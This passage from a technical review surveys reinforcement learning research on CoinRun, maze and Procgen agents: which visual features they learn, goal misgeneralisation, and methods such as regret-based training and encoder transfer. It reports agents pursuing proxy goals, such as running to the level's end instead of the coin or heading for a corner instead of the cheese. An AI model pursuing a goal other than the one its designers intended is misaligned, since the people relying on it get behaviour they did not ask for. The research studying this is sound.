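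The network's design mattered too. The researchers reduced a standard network from 12 convolutional layers to five, which concentrated the object features in one layer. Otherwise, these features would have been spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable ones. A variety of levels may therefore not be enough to make features easy to find.

### Visual shortcuts

Another way to find out what a feature detects is to start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the feature responds as strongly as possible. In networks trained to classify photographs, this often produces recognisable textures and parts of objects. For the CoinRun agent, it produced only shapeless clouds of colour. The results did not improve when the researchers changed how far the image was randomly shifted during the process, penalised extreme colours, or retrained the agent with noisy images or randomly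 generated artwork.

The researchers suspect that CoinRun doesn't require much vision. An agent can identify a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels found on nothing else in the game. This shortcut works on the game's screens but behaves unpredictably on the artificial images the method generates. Consistent with this, just ten combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution in one frame.

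Randomly generated artwork made the images more varied but the features no easier to visualise, which also complicates the hypothesis. The researchers suggest that diversity may have to be judged by what the task demands. If the same shortcut still works on the new artwork, the agent does not need to learn anything more general.

### Does the coin detector depend on its surroundings?

In normal CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level. When it is placed at random, CoinRun agents run past it. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, applied the same tools to this modified version and found that the coin generally received no positive attribution. They also found no feature that detected coins regardless of their surroundings. Some features responded to coins and buzzsaws, or to coins and coloured ground. In one full episode,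 the value estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than when it saw the coin.

This suggests that the "coin" feature partly depended on the coin's usual position. The hallucinated coin fits that explanation, since it was also next to a wall. But jbkjr and Langosco considered the feature analysis inconclusive, and one of the original CoinRun researchers replied with further doubts. The test used a slightly different version of CoinRun without the speed squares, so the coin's position wasn't the only change. The directions were also chosen from the altered game, so a coin direction may still have existed but been too weak to rank among the top few.

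The reply also warned about naming features from their strongest examples. In the original study, every one of one feature's strongest examples contained a buzzsaw, but the feature often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw. Similarly, a feature that gives coins only a little weight could look like a coin detector if its strongest examples all contain coins.

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, ran a related experiment. To test whether networks could recognise when the agent reaches the coin, Filan trained them to predict CoinRun's reward from two successive frames. The training data was about a million steps of play recorded from a trained agent. These networks are not reinforcement learning agents, because they learned from labelled examples and chose no actions, but they had to recognise the same event.

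Their predictions on held-out play had a mean squared error of about 0.04, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average. Filan then edited 16 pairs of frames in which the agent reached the coin, and also tried random noise. The table gives the average predicted reward.

| Input | Correct reward | Network trained for 15 passes | Network trained for 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
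| Agent and coin moved to the left | 10 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Agent jumping up to a coin overhead | 10 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| The same random noise in both frames | 0 | 9.9 | 70.5 |

The networks had not learned a general rule that touching the coin brings a reward. When the coin was above the agent, the predicted reward fell almost to zero, even though both were plainly visible. Linear probes also recovered the distance between agent and coin poorly. Even on frames where the coin was in view, the best probe only roughly halved the error of always guessing the average distance. But the probes first averaged each channel over the whole image, which discards much of the information about position.

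The training data came from nearly 10,000 episodes, so the networks saw many different levels, but the coin's place at the end of each level hardly varied. This fits the diversity hypothesis if diversity means variation in the relationship that a feature has to capture, and not just a large number of levels.

### Finding the cheese in a maze

Studies of a different game have also found object detectors. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The researchers found that 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's location about halfway through the agent's 15 convolutional layers.

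They tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones from another maze. The swap changed the agent's preferred action at a key junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the agent mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

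Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more strongly than editing all 11 channels did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network had other ways of tracking the cheese. The CoinRun agent likewise had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so finding one detector in a network doesn't mean that researchers have found them all.

During this agent's training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five-square area in the top right corner. The channels still tracked the cheese when it was elsewhere, although the agent sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. Convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole image, so a detector learned in one corner can work elsewhere. Varying an object's position during training may therefore matter less for learning to detect the object than for learning to pursue it.

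Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, tried to read a cheese detector directly from the weights. They replaced the usual ReLU units with products of two filters, u and v, which can be rewritten exactly as

(u · x)(v · x) = ¼ ((u + v) · x)² − ¼ ((u − v) · x)²

Each product is the difference between two squared filter responses, one that raises the output and one that lowers it. Agents built this way performed about as well as ordinary agents on four games.

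For a direction that a probe had linked to the cheese, the strongest positive filter responded to many parts of the maze, but most strongly to the cheese. The strongest negative filter reduced the responses to everything else, so together they formed a cheese detector. However, it took 16 components to capture 90% of the probe's weights, so no single direction represented the cheese. The probe also tested for cheese at only one position and was already almost perfect on the first layer's output, so its accuracy shows little about what later layers had learned. Oozeer and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

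### Grouping situations instead of objects

An agent might also represent whole situations, such as standing on a ledge before a high jump. Zahavy and colleagues found signs of this in their maps of Atari agents, but Atari scenes vary so little that frames may have clustered because their pixels were similar. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) looked for clusters of frames showing the same situation in four Procgen games, where the scenery changes from level to level.

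One study added a module to a PPO agent that compresses each representation to a point on a two-dimensional map, in a way meant to preserve the distances between representations. The module then assigns each point to the nearest of eight cluster centres, which also adjust during training. The policy receives the cluster's number as an extra input. Agents with the module scored about as well as ordinary PPO agents.

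In Ninja, where the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom, one cluster held frames in which the agent was about to jump to a higher ledge, and another held frames in which the next ledge was level or lower. Frames within a cluster could look very different from one another. Their average pixel distance from the cluster's mean image was 142, compared with 88 for clusters from an untrained network. In Jumper, the difference was small (110 against 105). Fifteen people watched clips from three of the games and rated, among other things, whether each cluster showed a consistent skill. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5.

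The clusters did not always depend on the objects that brought the reward. In Ninja, frames joined the "approach the mushroom" cluster when the right-hand wall came into view, whether or not the mushroom was visible. In one episode, the agent went back and forth on a ledge near the wall for a long time with no mushroom in sight. In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot using an on-screen radar and distance bar. When the researchers erased the carrot from one frame, the frame stayed in the "touching the carrot" cluster, so the radar and bar were probably enough to place it there.

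These results don't show that reward alone produces such clusters, because the module's own losses also trained the network and encouraged points to form dense groups. A t-SNE map of an ordinary PPO agent in CoinRun showed no clear clusters. The ratings lack a baseline, because the raters saw no clips grouped at random or by an untrained network. The raters had also read a description of each skill, which may have made the clips seem more consistent.

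### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly replicated or refuted the diversity hypothesis. The closest test is an experiment by Beylier and colleagues, in which PPO agents controlled a simulated arm and had to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. When the buttons stayed in place, the agents relied heavily on input about the arm's position. When the buttons shifted at random during training, saliency on the buttons was significantly higher.

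This agrees with the idea that agents learn to look at an object only when its position varies. But the agents with moving buttons had barely learned the task. They scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the others, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in training. The study also measured only how much the agents relied on the buttons, not whether they had an interpretable button feature.

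Beylier and colleagues tracked how agents learn to distinguish similar objects in a version of Pong with two balls. Saliency moved from the displayed scores to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own paddle. This last shift coincided with better play. Early in training, saliency was nearly the same for both balls and for both paddles, but the differences grew with practice. Trained agents preferred to hit the ball with the higher saliency, even when the balls' colours were swapped, so they must have told the balls apart by something other than colour. Agents that earned nothing from the second ball still attended to it and sometimes hit it, so an object can influence an agent without bringing a reward.

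Most recent work on individual features has moved to large robot policies, where separate object channels like those in CoinRun are hard to find. Ahmed and colleagues report that no single activation in the policies they studied has a meaning a person could name. They attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that even sparse autoencoders, which try to separate those directions, may not recover clean concepts. It therefore starts from events in the robot's behaviour and looks for features that match them. OpenVLA and π0.5, two of the policies Ahmed and colleagues examined, learned from demonstrations, so the contrast with CoinRun could come from their size, their training method or their more complex visual input.

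## Which feature does an agent use when several predict the reward?

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin always lies next to the wall at the end of the level, so an agent can earn every reward by heading for either one. Reward alone can't determine which one it learns to use. In experiments, the choice depended on how visible each feature was, what the agent had learned earlier and sometimes the random starting weights. The choice can be observed only when the features no longer appear together, and the agent may then skilfully pursue the wrong one.

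### Coin and wall

Suppose the one-feature encoder from the earlier coin-and-background example instead has the pixels "coin" and "wall", which are both lit in every frame, and the reward is always 1. Both weights start at zero and each update adds the same amount to both, so learning stops at (0.5, 0.5). In the earlier example, the background lost its weight because it also appeared without a reward, but here no frame has one pixel lit without the other.

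If the wall pixel is twice as bright, every frame becomes (1, 2). Each update then moves the wall's weight twice as far as the coin's, and learning stops at weights of (0.2, 0.4). The value estimate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1, of which the wall contributes 0.8. This estimate is correct, as it was before the wall was brightened, and weights of (1, 0) or (0, 0.5) would also give the correct value. But with weights of (0.2, 0.4), a coin without the wall would give an estimate of only 0.2.

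Frames that show one feature without the other fix this, but slowly if they are rare. Suppose 2% of frames show the coin without the wall and still bring a reward of 1. Only the weights (1, 0) now predict every reward. However, the average update reduces the error common to most frames about 300 times faster than it shifts weight from the wall to the coin. The weights first approach (0.2, 0.4) and then move slowly towards (1, 0). If training stops in between, the average error is small but the estimate still depends mostly on the wall.

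### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something that merely coincided with the rewarded goal during training. If an agent instead dies or gets stuck, that is a failure of capability.

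To make the distinction precise, the researchers compare two explanations of an agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

p_agt averages over possible goals R, and p_dev over fixed rules d for reacting to observations, with their prior probabilities η as weights. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new conditions but p_agt is, on average, larger than p_dev. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 7% for a path that wandered at random. The sums are too hard to compute for most games, so the researchers relied on behaviour for CoinRun.

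An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found in *CoinRun* that a normally trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, while a routine that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and higher percentages reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but varied how far the coin moved. Agents trained with coins placed within the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

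Varying a feature slightly during training does not always stop an agent from relying on it. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Enlarging the area where the cheese could appear in training helped, but the agents still relied on location until the area was quite large.

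### Different cues for the actor and critic

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 CoinRun images, with and without a visible coin, at different stages of the level. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. They then let agents pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but agents kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times they reached it.

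The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. They shared a convolutional encoder, so the same visual features led to two different errors. This fits the difference between value and policy heads described earlier, since moving right is usually a good action wherever the agent stands.

Neither these tests nor the search for a coin detector described earlier shows whether the encoder could still detect a moved coin. Jacob Hilton, first author of the 2020 study of the CoinRun agent, pointed out that the missing speed squares took the test images further from the training data than the researchers had realised. He added that a moved coin might receive less credit because the lower layers respond to it less or because the upper layers give that response less weight. He suspected a mixture of both.

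In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found indirect evidence that little information about the coin reaches the end of a CoinRun agent's network. They trained a second policy on levels with moved coins to decide when the agent should let an expert choose the action. The table shows how often the second policy called the expert.

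| What the second policy received | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's last hidden layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The second policy, which decided when to call the expert, saw only the agent's last hidden layer. It tended to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation doesn't capture the coin. A probe would test this more directly, since the second policy may have used ledges because they were an easier cue. The coin could also be readable from earlier layers, which they did not test.

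### Detecting the cheese without always pursuing it

The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied represents the cheese, even though it sometimes ignores it. Eleven channels halfway through its network track the cheese, even outside the five-by-five-square area where the cheese appeared in training. The agent had a reason to locate the cheese because the cheese's position varied within that area. In CoinRun, the coin was always next to the wall, so the agent had much less reason to locate the coin separately.

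To find out when the agent pursued the cheese, Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy:

- from the cheese to the corner, in a straight line
- from the split to the cheese, in a straight line
- from the split to the cheese, in steps through the maze

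The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps. Cheese that looks closer therefore attracts the agent more, even when the route through the maze is no shorter.

Swapping activations between mazes also showed that the cheese's influence depends on its location. When the 11 channels carried activations from a maze with cheese near the corner, the agent went to that position, but it ignored the position if the cheese was far from the corner. The later layers therefore receive the cheese's location but don't always use it.

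The researchers also measured how well raising activations steers the agent when the maze contains no cheese. They targeted one square at a time and calculated the typical probability of each move along the direct route to it. In 13-by-13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Steering was harder when the target square was farther from the route to the top right corner.

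Another experiment used a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the agent much less likely to move towards the cheese, and the agent often behaved as if the cheese were absent. Adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects, so the cheese and the corner seem to influence the agent at least partly independently.

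### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues also tested two visual cues, colour and shape, against each other. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, apparently preferring the matching colour to the matching shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents favour one feature over another. They noticed that the gem was easier to see than the line in the original images, because shrinking the screen to the agent's 64 by 64 pixels made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends.

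They first trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

The image stores separate red, green and blue values for each pixel, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel.

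| Channel the agent uses | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Green | Visible | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. If the line is green, the agent can see both objects and may choose by shape. Nothing in training favours the green channel over the red one, because the yellow line is equally bright in both.

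To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, and the agents split roughly evenly between the two. As expected, those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, so the colour channel is an important but incomplete explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it also responded to shape.

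They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. One trained agent, or even a few, may therefore give a misleading picture of what a training method produces.

### The effect of earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced generalisation more than colour did. They trained PPO agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, in either one stage or two stages with different goals. They then offered each agent every pair of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and fitted a model to the choices to estimate how strongly each feature influenced generalisation.

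| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

An agent trained to reach a red cross preferred other crosses to other red objects, but one trained to reach a red diamond preferred other red objects to other diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Shapes were easier to see than in the original colour test because each maze square was about 16 pixels wide, compared with less than 3 in the largest of the earlier mazes. This may help explain why the two studies disagree.

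The model is a general version of the coin-and-wall example. Let φ list an object's features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the rest. The object's value is φ · Sw, where w holds the learned weights and the matrix S determines how strongly each feature drives learning. If training continues until the goal's value reaches a target v, the weights change from w₀ to

w = w₀ + ((v − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) Sᵀφ

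For the coin and the brighter wall, S has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and v is 1. Starting from zero, the formula gives (0.2, 0.4), as before. It also predicts what happens if the agent trains on the coin alone before or after seeing both.

| Training | Weights | Value of coin alone | Value of wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall together | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Coin alone, then both together | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
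| Both together, then coin alone | (1, 0.4) | 1 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the coin already predicts the whole reward, so there is no prediction error left to increase the wall's value. In the third row, the coin gains its full value, but the wall keeps the value it gained earlier. Brown and Young saw both effects in their agents. Features from the first goal remained attractive after training on the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, agents valued the second goal's new feature much less.

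The model, which used 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, correctly predicted 79% to 88% of clear preferences, depending on how the calculation treated episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that ignored the first stage predicted 72% to 77%. Ignoring only the order of the stages reduced overall accuracy by less than a percentage point. The study trained each agent with a single random seed, so it can't show how much preferences would vary between seeds.

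### Asking for help or choosing between goals

Designers who don't know which features the training levels fail to separate can have the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh and colleagues first had a CoinRun agent ask an expert when its action probabilities showed uncertainty, but it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. Asking when its last hidden layer showed unusual activity worked better, but no better than asking equally often at random times. A detector can't react to a moved coin if the layer it monitors contains no information about the coin.

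Armstrong and colleagues instead used unlabelled examples from the new conditions. Their company's proprietary algorithm, ACE, analysed 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any rewards. It produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for reaching the coin. After a person chose the second, the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps and collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two, without human input, collected it in 65.4%. The method needs levels where an agent can achieve one possible goal without achieving the other, but it does not need the rewards from those levels.

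*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes another source of information for the cheese maze. The method trains a reward model on a language model's preferences, then uses that reward model to continue training the agent.

### Training on levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested methods that automatically look for levels that expose a wrong goal. These methods use *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level θ and the return of the current policy π:

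G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training provides only a weak signal to change it. But its regret on one of those rare levels may be close to 1. Training that concentrates on the levels with the highest regret will therefore include them much more often.

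Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in an ideal case. If a policy's worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. But under ordinary training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can come within ε of the best return if at most a fraction ε of the levels distinguish the goals.

They tested the idea on three maze tasks, varying the proportion of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Langosco and colleagues had found that agents trained with few keys later collected far more than they needed, and sometimes tried to reach the keys shown in the on-screen inventory.

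Ordinary training needed about 10% separating levels in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method worked with 1% separating levels. The most successful method, ACCEL, stores levels with high regret and randomly edits them to make new ones. When a separate program calculated the exact regret, ACCEL worked well in all three tasks, even with the lowest nonzero proportion of such levels.

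In practice, regret usually has to be estimated, for example from the best return the agent has achieved on a level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key task. Agents rarely achieved a high return by chance on the separating levels, so their estimated regret there was low. When training included no separating levels, ACCEL could prevent the failure only if its edits could create some.

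The method also assumes that the reward is correct on these unusual levels. The results show that regret can help an agent learn which goal to pursue. However, the agents received grids of true-or-false values instead of ordinary images, so the experiments did not test whether regret would help a visual encoder learn to recognise an object it had previously ignored.

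## Do reward-shaped representations carry over to new scenes and new tasks?

Researchers test transfer in two ways. One is to change the scene but keep the task, as when an agent trained on 200 levels of a game plays a level it has never seen. The network gets no further training, so this tests the encoder and the policy together. The other is to change the task but keep the world, for example by moving the goal within a familiar maze. Researchers then train the agent again, usually with new heads on the old encoder, and measure whether it learns faster than it would from scratch. An encoder can pass one test and fail the other. For example, an encoder that detects only when to jump may work in every level of a jumping game but be useless for any other task.

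### Memorising levels

An agent with few training levels can earn reward by recognising each level and repeating what worked there. In the assembly-line example described earlier, Garcin and colleagues imagine an agent that learns that three objects on the line mean level 1, where the triangle is defective. This rule works throughout training but fails on a new level that also has three objects. An agent can also identify a level by its distinctive background.

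Garcin and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. If Z is the actor's representation, L the level and n the number of training levels, then

(average return on training levels) − (average return on all levels) ≤ √( (2D² / n) × I(Z; L) )

where D is large enough that every value lies between −D/2 and D/2. The information is in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits.

Suppose values lie between −10 and 10, so D is 20, and the actor's features hold 2.5 units of information about the level. With 200 training levels, that is enough to narrow the level down to about 16 equally likely candidates, and the gap can be at most √(4 × 2.5) ≈ 3.16. With 2,000 levels and the same information, the gap can be at most 1.0.

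| Information about the level | Largest gap, 200 levels | Largest gap, 2,000 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 units | 2.83 | 0.89 |
| 2.5 units | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| Enough to identify every level | 4.60 | 1.74 |

The first two rows differ by 20%, the share of level information that PPO's actor lost when it got its own encoder. This reduction lowers the limit by only about a tenth, while training on ten times as many levels lowers it by two thirds. In CoinRun, too, agents that trained on more levels completed more new ones, and their features became easier to interpret.

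The bound is only an upper limit on the gap. An actor can encode which level it is in without using that information to choose actions, so encoding a lot of level information doesn't necessarily produce a large gap.

### Sharper images

Agents usually play Procgen from 64 by 64 pixel images, in which it is hard to tell which way the agent's own fish is facing in Bigfish. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) rendered all 16 games at five sizes, from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels, without changing how much of the scene is visible. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each game, with five runs per setting.

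The benefit depended on how the encoder ends. The standard encoder passes on every filter's response at every position, so the next layer needs more weights for larger images. In the widest network tested, that layer has about 2.1 million weights for 64-pixel images and 6.4 million for 112-pixel images. The alternative averages each filter's responses over the whole image, so the layer has about 33,000 weights at any image size.

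On a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 1, the averaging encoder reached 0.674 on new levels at the largest image size. This was 28% higher than the standard encoder's best score, 0.527 at 80 pixels, but the difference reflects both architecture and resolution. The gap between scores on training levels and new levels isolates the effect of resolution better. In the widest averaging network, this gap fell from about 0.3 at 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112, although some of that improvement only recovers detail already present at the usual 64 pixels.

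Sharper images still helped when agents could train on unlimited levels, though by less. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from seeing better rather than from generalizing better to new levels. In a harder version of the benchmark, where agents were further from perfect play, both encoders performed better at 96 pixels.

Trumpp and colleagues also measured saliency in Starpilot, a shooting game. With the averaging encoder, the share of the image that had little effect on the policy rose from about 72% with 64-pixel images to 82% with 112-pixel images. With the standard encoder, that share barely changed on new levels. This suggests that sharper images let a policy depend on fewer parts of the scene, but the evidence comes from gradient heatmaps in a single game. Training on the sharper images also took about 2.7 times as long.

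### Masking what the policy uses

Another approach removes irrelevant information inside the network. A common method trains a second network to darken irrelevant pixels. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out that this network takes the whole image as input, so an unfamiliar background can cause errors in the mask as well as in the policy.

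They used an attention network, which divides the image into patches and combines information from different patches using learned weights. Their method switches off individual links between patches. In the first layer, each switch depends only on the features of the two patches it connects, so a change elsewhere in the image leaves it alone. An added loss keeps most links off:

(α − A / A_max)²

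A is the number of open paths from the patches to the output through all the layers, A_max is the largest possible number, and α is the target share, set to 5%.

Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of ten Procgen games, with ten runs each, and tested them on 100 new levels. The table gives the average returns in two games.

| Agent | Dodgeball, training | Dodgeball, new | Maze, training | Maze, new |
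|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 6.90 | 2.19 | 9.26 | 4.69 |
| Attention | 5.33 | 3.85 | 5.78 | 4.88 |
| Attention with masked pixels | 6.81 | 4.86 | 6.34 | 4.49 |
| Attention with masked links | 13.24 | 10.95 | 9.77 | 5.41 |

Masked links scored higher than plain attention on new levels in all ten games. But in nine of the ten they also raised the score on the training levels, so much of the gain comes from learning the game better. In Maze, the gap between training and new-level scores grew from 0.90 to 4.36. Horsch and colleagues expected little benefit there, because finding a way through a maze requires most of the image, whereas a Dodgeball player can mostly react to what is nearby.

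The agents' attention maps from Dodgeball show what they may have relied on. In a training level, the agent with plain attention and the one with masked pixels both gave weight to parts of the wall layout that could identify the level. The agent with masked links concentrated on its own surroundings, both there and in a new level. These are single examples, and the study didn't test whether changing the walls would change the agents' behaviour.

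### Failing to see or failing to learn

An agent may score low on new levels because it can't make out the scene or because it hasn't learned what to do in it. To separate these causes, Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*, trained PPO agents on 500 levels of each Procgen game with one of three inputs: the normal image, a mask that separates objects from background, or a mask that labels every kind of object. If agents do much better with the masks, the game's scenes are hard to make out from the normal image.

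To measure how hard a game is to learn, they gave every agent the labelled masks and made the reward less reliable. Each reward arrived with probability p and was multiplied by 1/p. With p at 0.25, a reward of 10 becomes 40 but arrives a quarter of the time. The average reward and the best policy stay the same, but the agent learns from a noisier signal.

| | Easier to learn | Harder to learn |
|---|---|---|
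| **Easier to see** | Fruitbot, Jumper, Miner, Heist, Chaser, Bossfight | Bigfish, Leaper |
| **Harder to see** | Caveflyer, Dodgeball, Plunder, CoinRun, Ninja, Climber, Starpilot | Maze |

The categories are relative to the other games, but they correctly predicted which games would benefit most from an encoder trained to pick out moving objects. Govindarajan and colleagues trained this encoder on video, without any reward, and gave its output to new agents in seven games. It helped more in games that were harder to see (a rank correlation of 0.79). Features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images and captions, did not help.

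Dodgeball, Starpilot and Maze are hard to see by this test and were also among the games that gained most from higher resolution. The two exceptions are Heist, which counts as easy to see but gained a lot, and CoinRun, which counts as hard to see but gained little. This is probably because the masks remove the background and label the objects, whereas higher resolution makes small objects clearer. CoinRun's large obstacles are clear enough at 64 pixels, so its agents may be struggling with the changing backgrounds instead. This can't be confirmed from the published score, because it averages the gains from the two masks, and labelled masks both remove the background and make objects clearer.

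### New goals in a familiar maze

The largest study of transfer to new tasks is Wang, Miahi and colleagues' *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained DQN agents to reach one goal in a small maze, using images that showed the agent's position but not the goal. They then froze the encoder and trained a new value network on top of it to reach a different goal. They tested 150 trained encoders on 173 goals, for a total of 25,950 combinations. The encoders differed in their auxiliary tasks and in the activation function of their last layer.

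Before the transfer, Wang and colleagues measured six properties of each encoder.

| Property | What a high score means | Level in the encoders that transferred best |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | Values change gently as the vector changes, so a simple head can learn them | High |
| Dynamics awareness | Successive states have closer vectors than random pairs | Medium to high |
| Diversity | States with similar values can still have different vectors | Medium to high |
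| Orthogonality | The vectors of different states point in unrelated directions | Medium |
| Sparsity | Most features are zero for any one state | Medium |
| Non-interference | Learning about some states does little damage to predictions for others | No clear pattern |

Dynamics awareness is the average distance between random pairs of states minus the average distance between successive states, all divided by the average distance between random pairs. If random pairs are 4 apart on average and successive states are 1 apart, the score is (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75.

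Diversity matters because a reward-trained encoder can fit its old goal too closely. For example, two squares on opposite sides of the goal, each ten steps away, have the same value, so an encoder trained only to predict that value can give them the same vector. If the goal then moves next to one of them, a new value network using these vectors can't tell which square is close to it.

This may explain why transfer depended so much on the activation function. With ReLU and no auxiliary task, agents using frozen encoders did worse on average than agents that learned from scratch. Many ReLU encoders helped with goals near the original one but severely hurt performance on distant goals. The alternative activation sorts each of the encoder's 32 outputs into 20 bins, only a few of which are active at a time. Encoders with this activation transferred well to both near and distant goals, with or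 without auxiliary tasks. They all had higher complexity reduction and diversity than any ReLU encoder. Giving the ReLU encoder the same number of features, 640, did not produce the same effect.

These properties are still a rough guide to transfer. Among ReLU encoders, transfer improved with complexity reduction and diversity. The other encoders already scored high on both, and the three that transferred best had relatively low scores within that group. Training on five extra goals improved transfer for ReLU encoders and worsened it for the rest. The study measured these properties without controlling them one at a time, so it can't show that any of them causes transfer. No encoder beat learning from scratch when the new value function was linear, so the result also depends on what comes after the encoder.

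Wang and colleagues found that transfer was also possible in Atari. They trained Rainbow agents on the default versions of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout, froze the encoders and trained new heads on other versions of the same games. These agents generally learned faster than agents trained from scratch. In Freeway, the benefit extended to versions with heavier traffic and with trucks instead of cars. Frozen random encoders mostly failed, but the new heads trained on only 10 million frames. Norton's agents with random filters needed far more than that on unaltered screens.

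### From one Atari game to another

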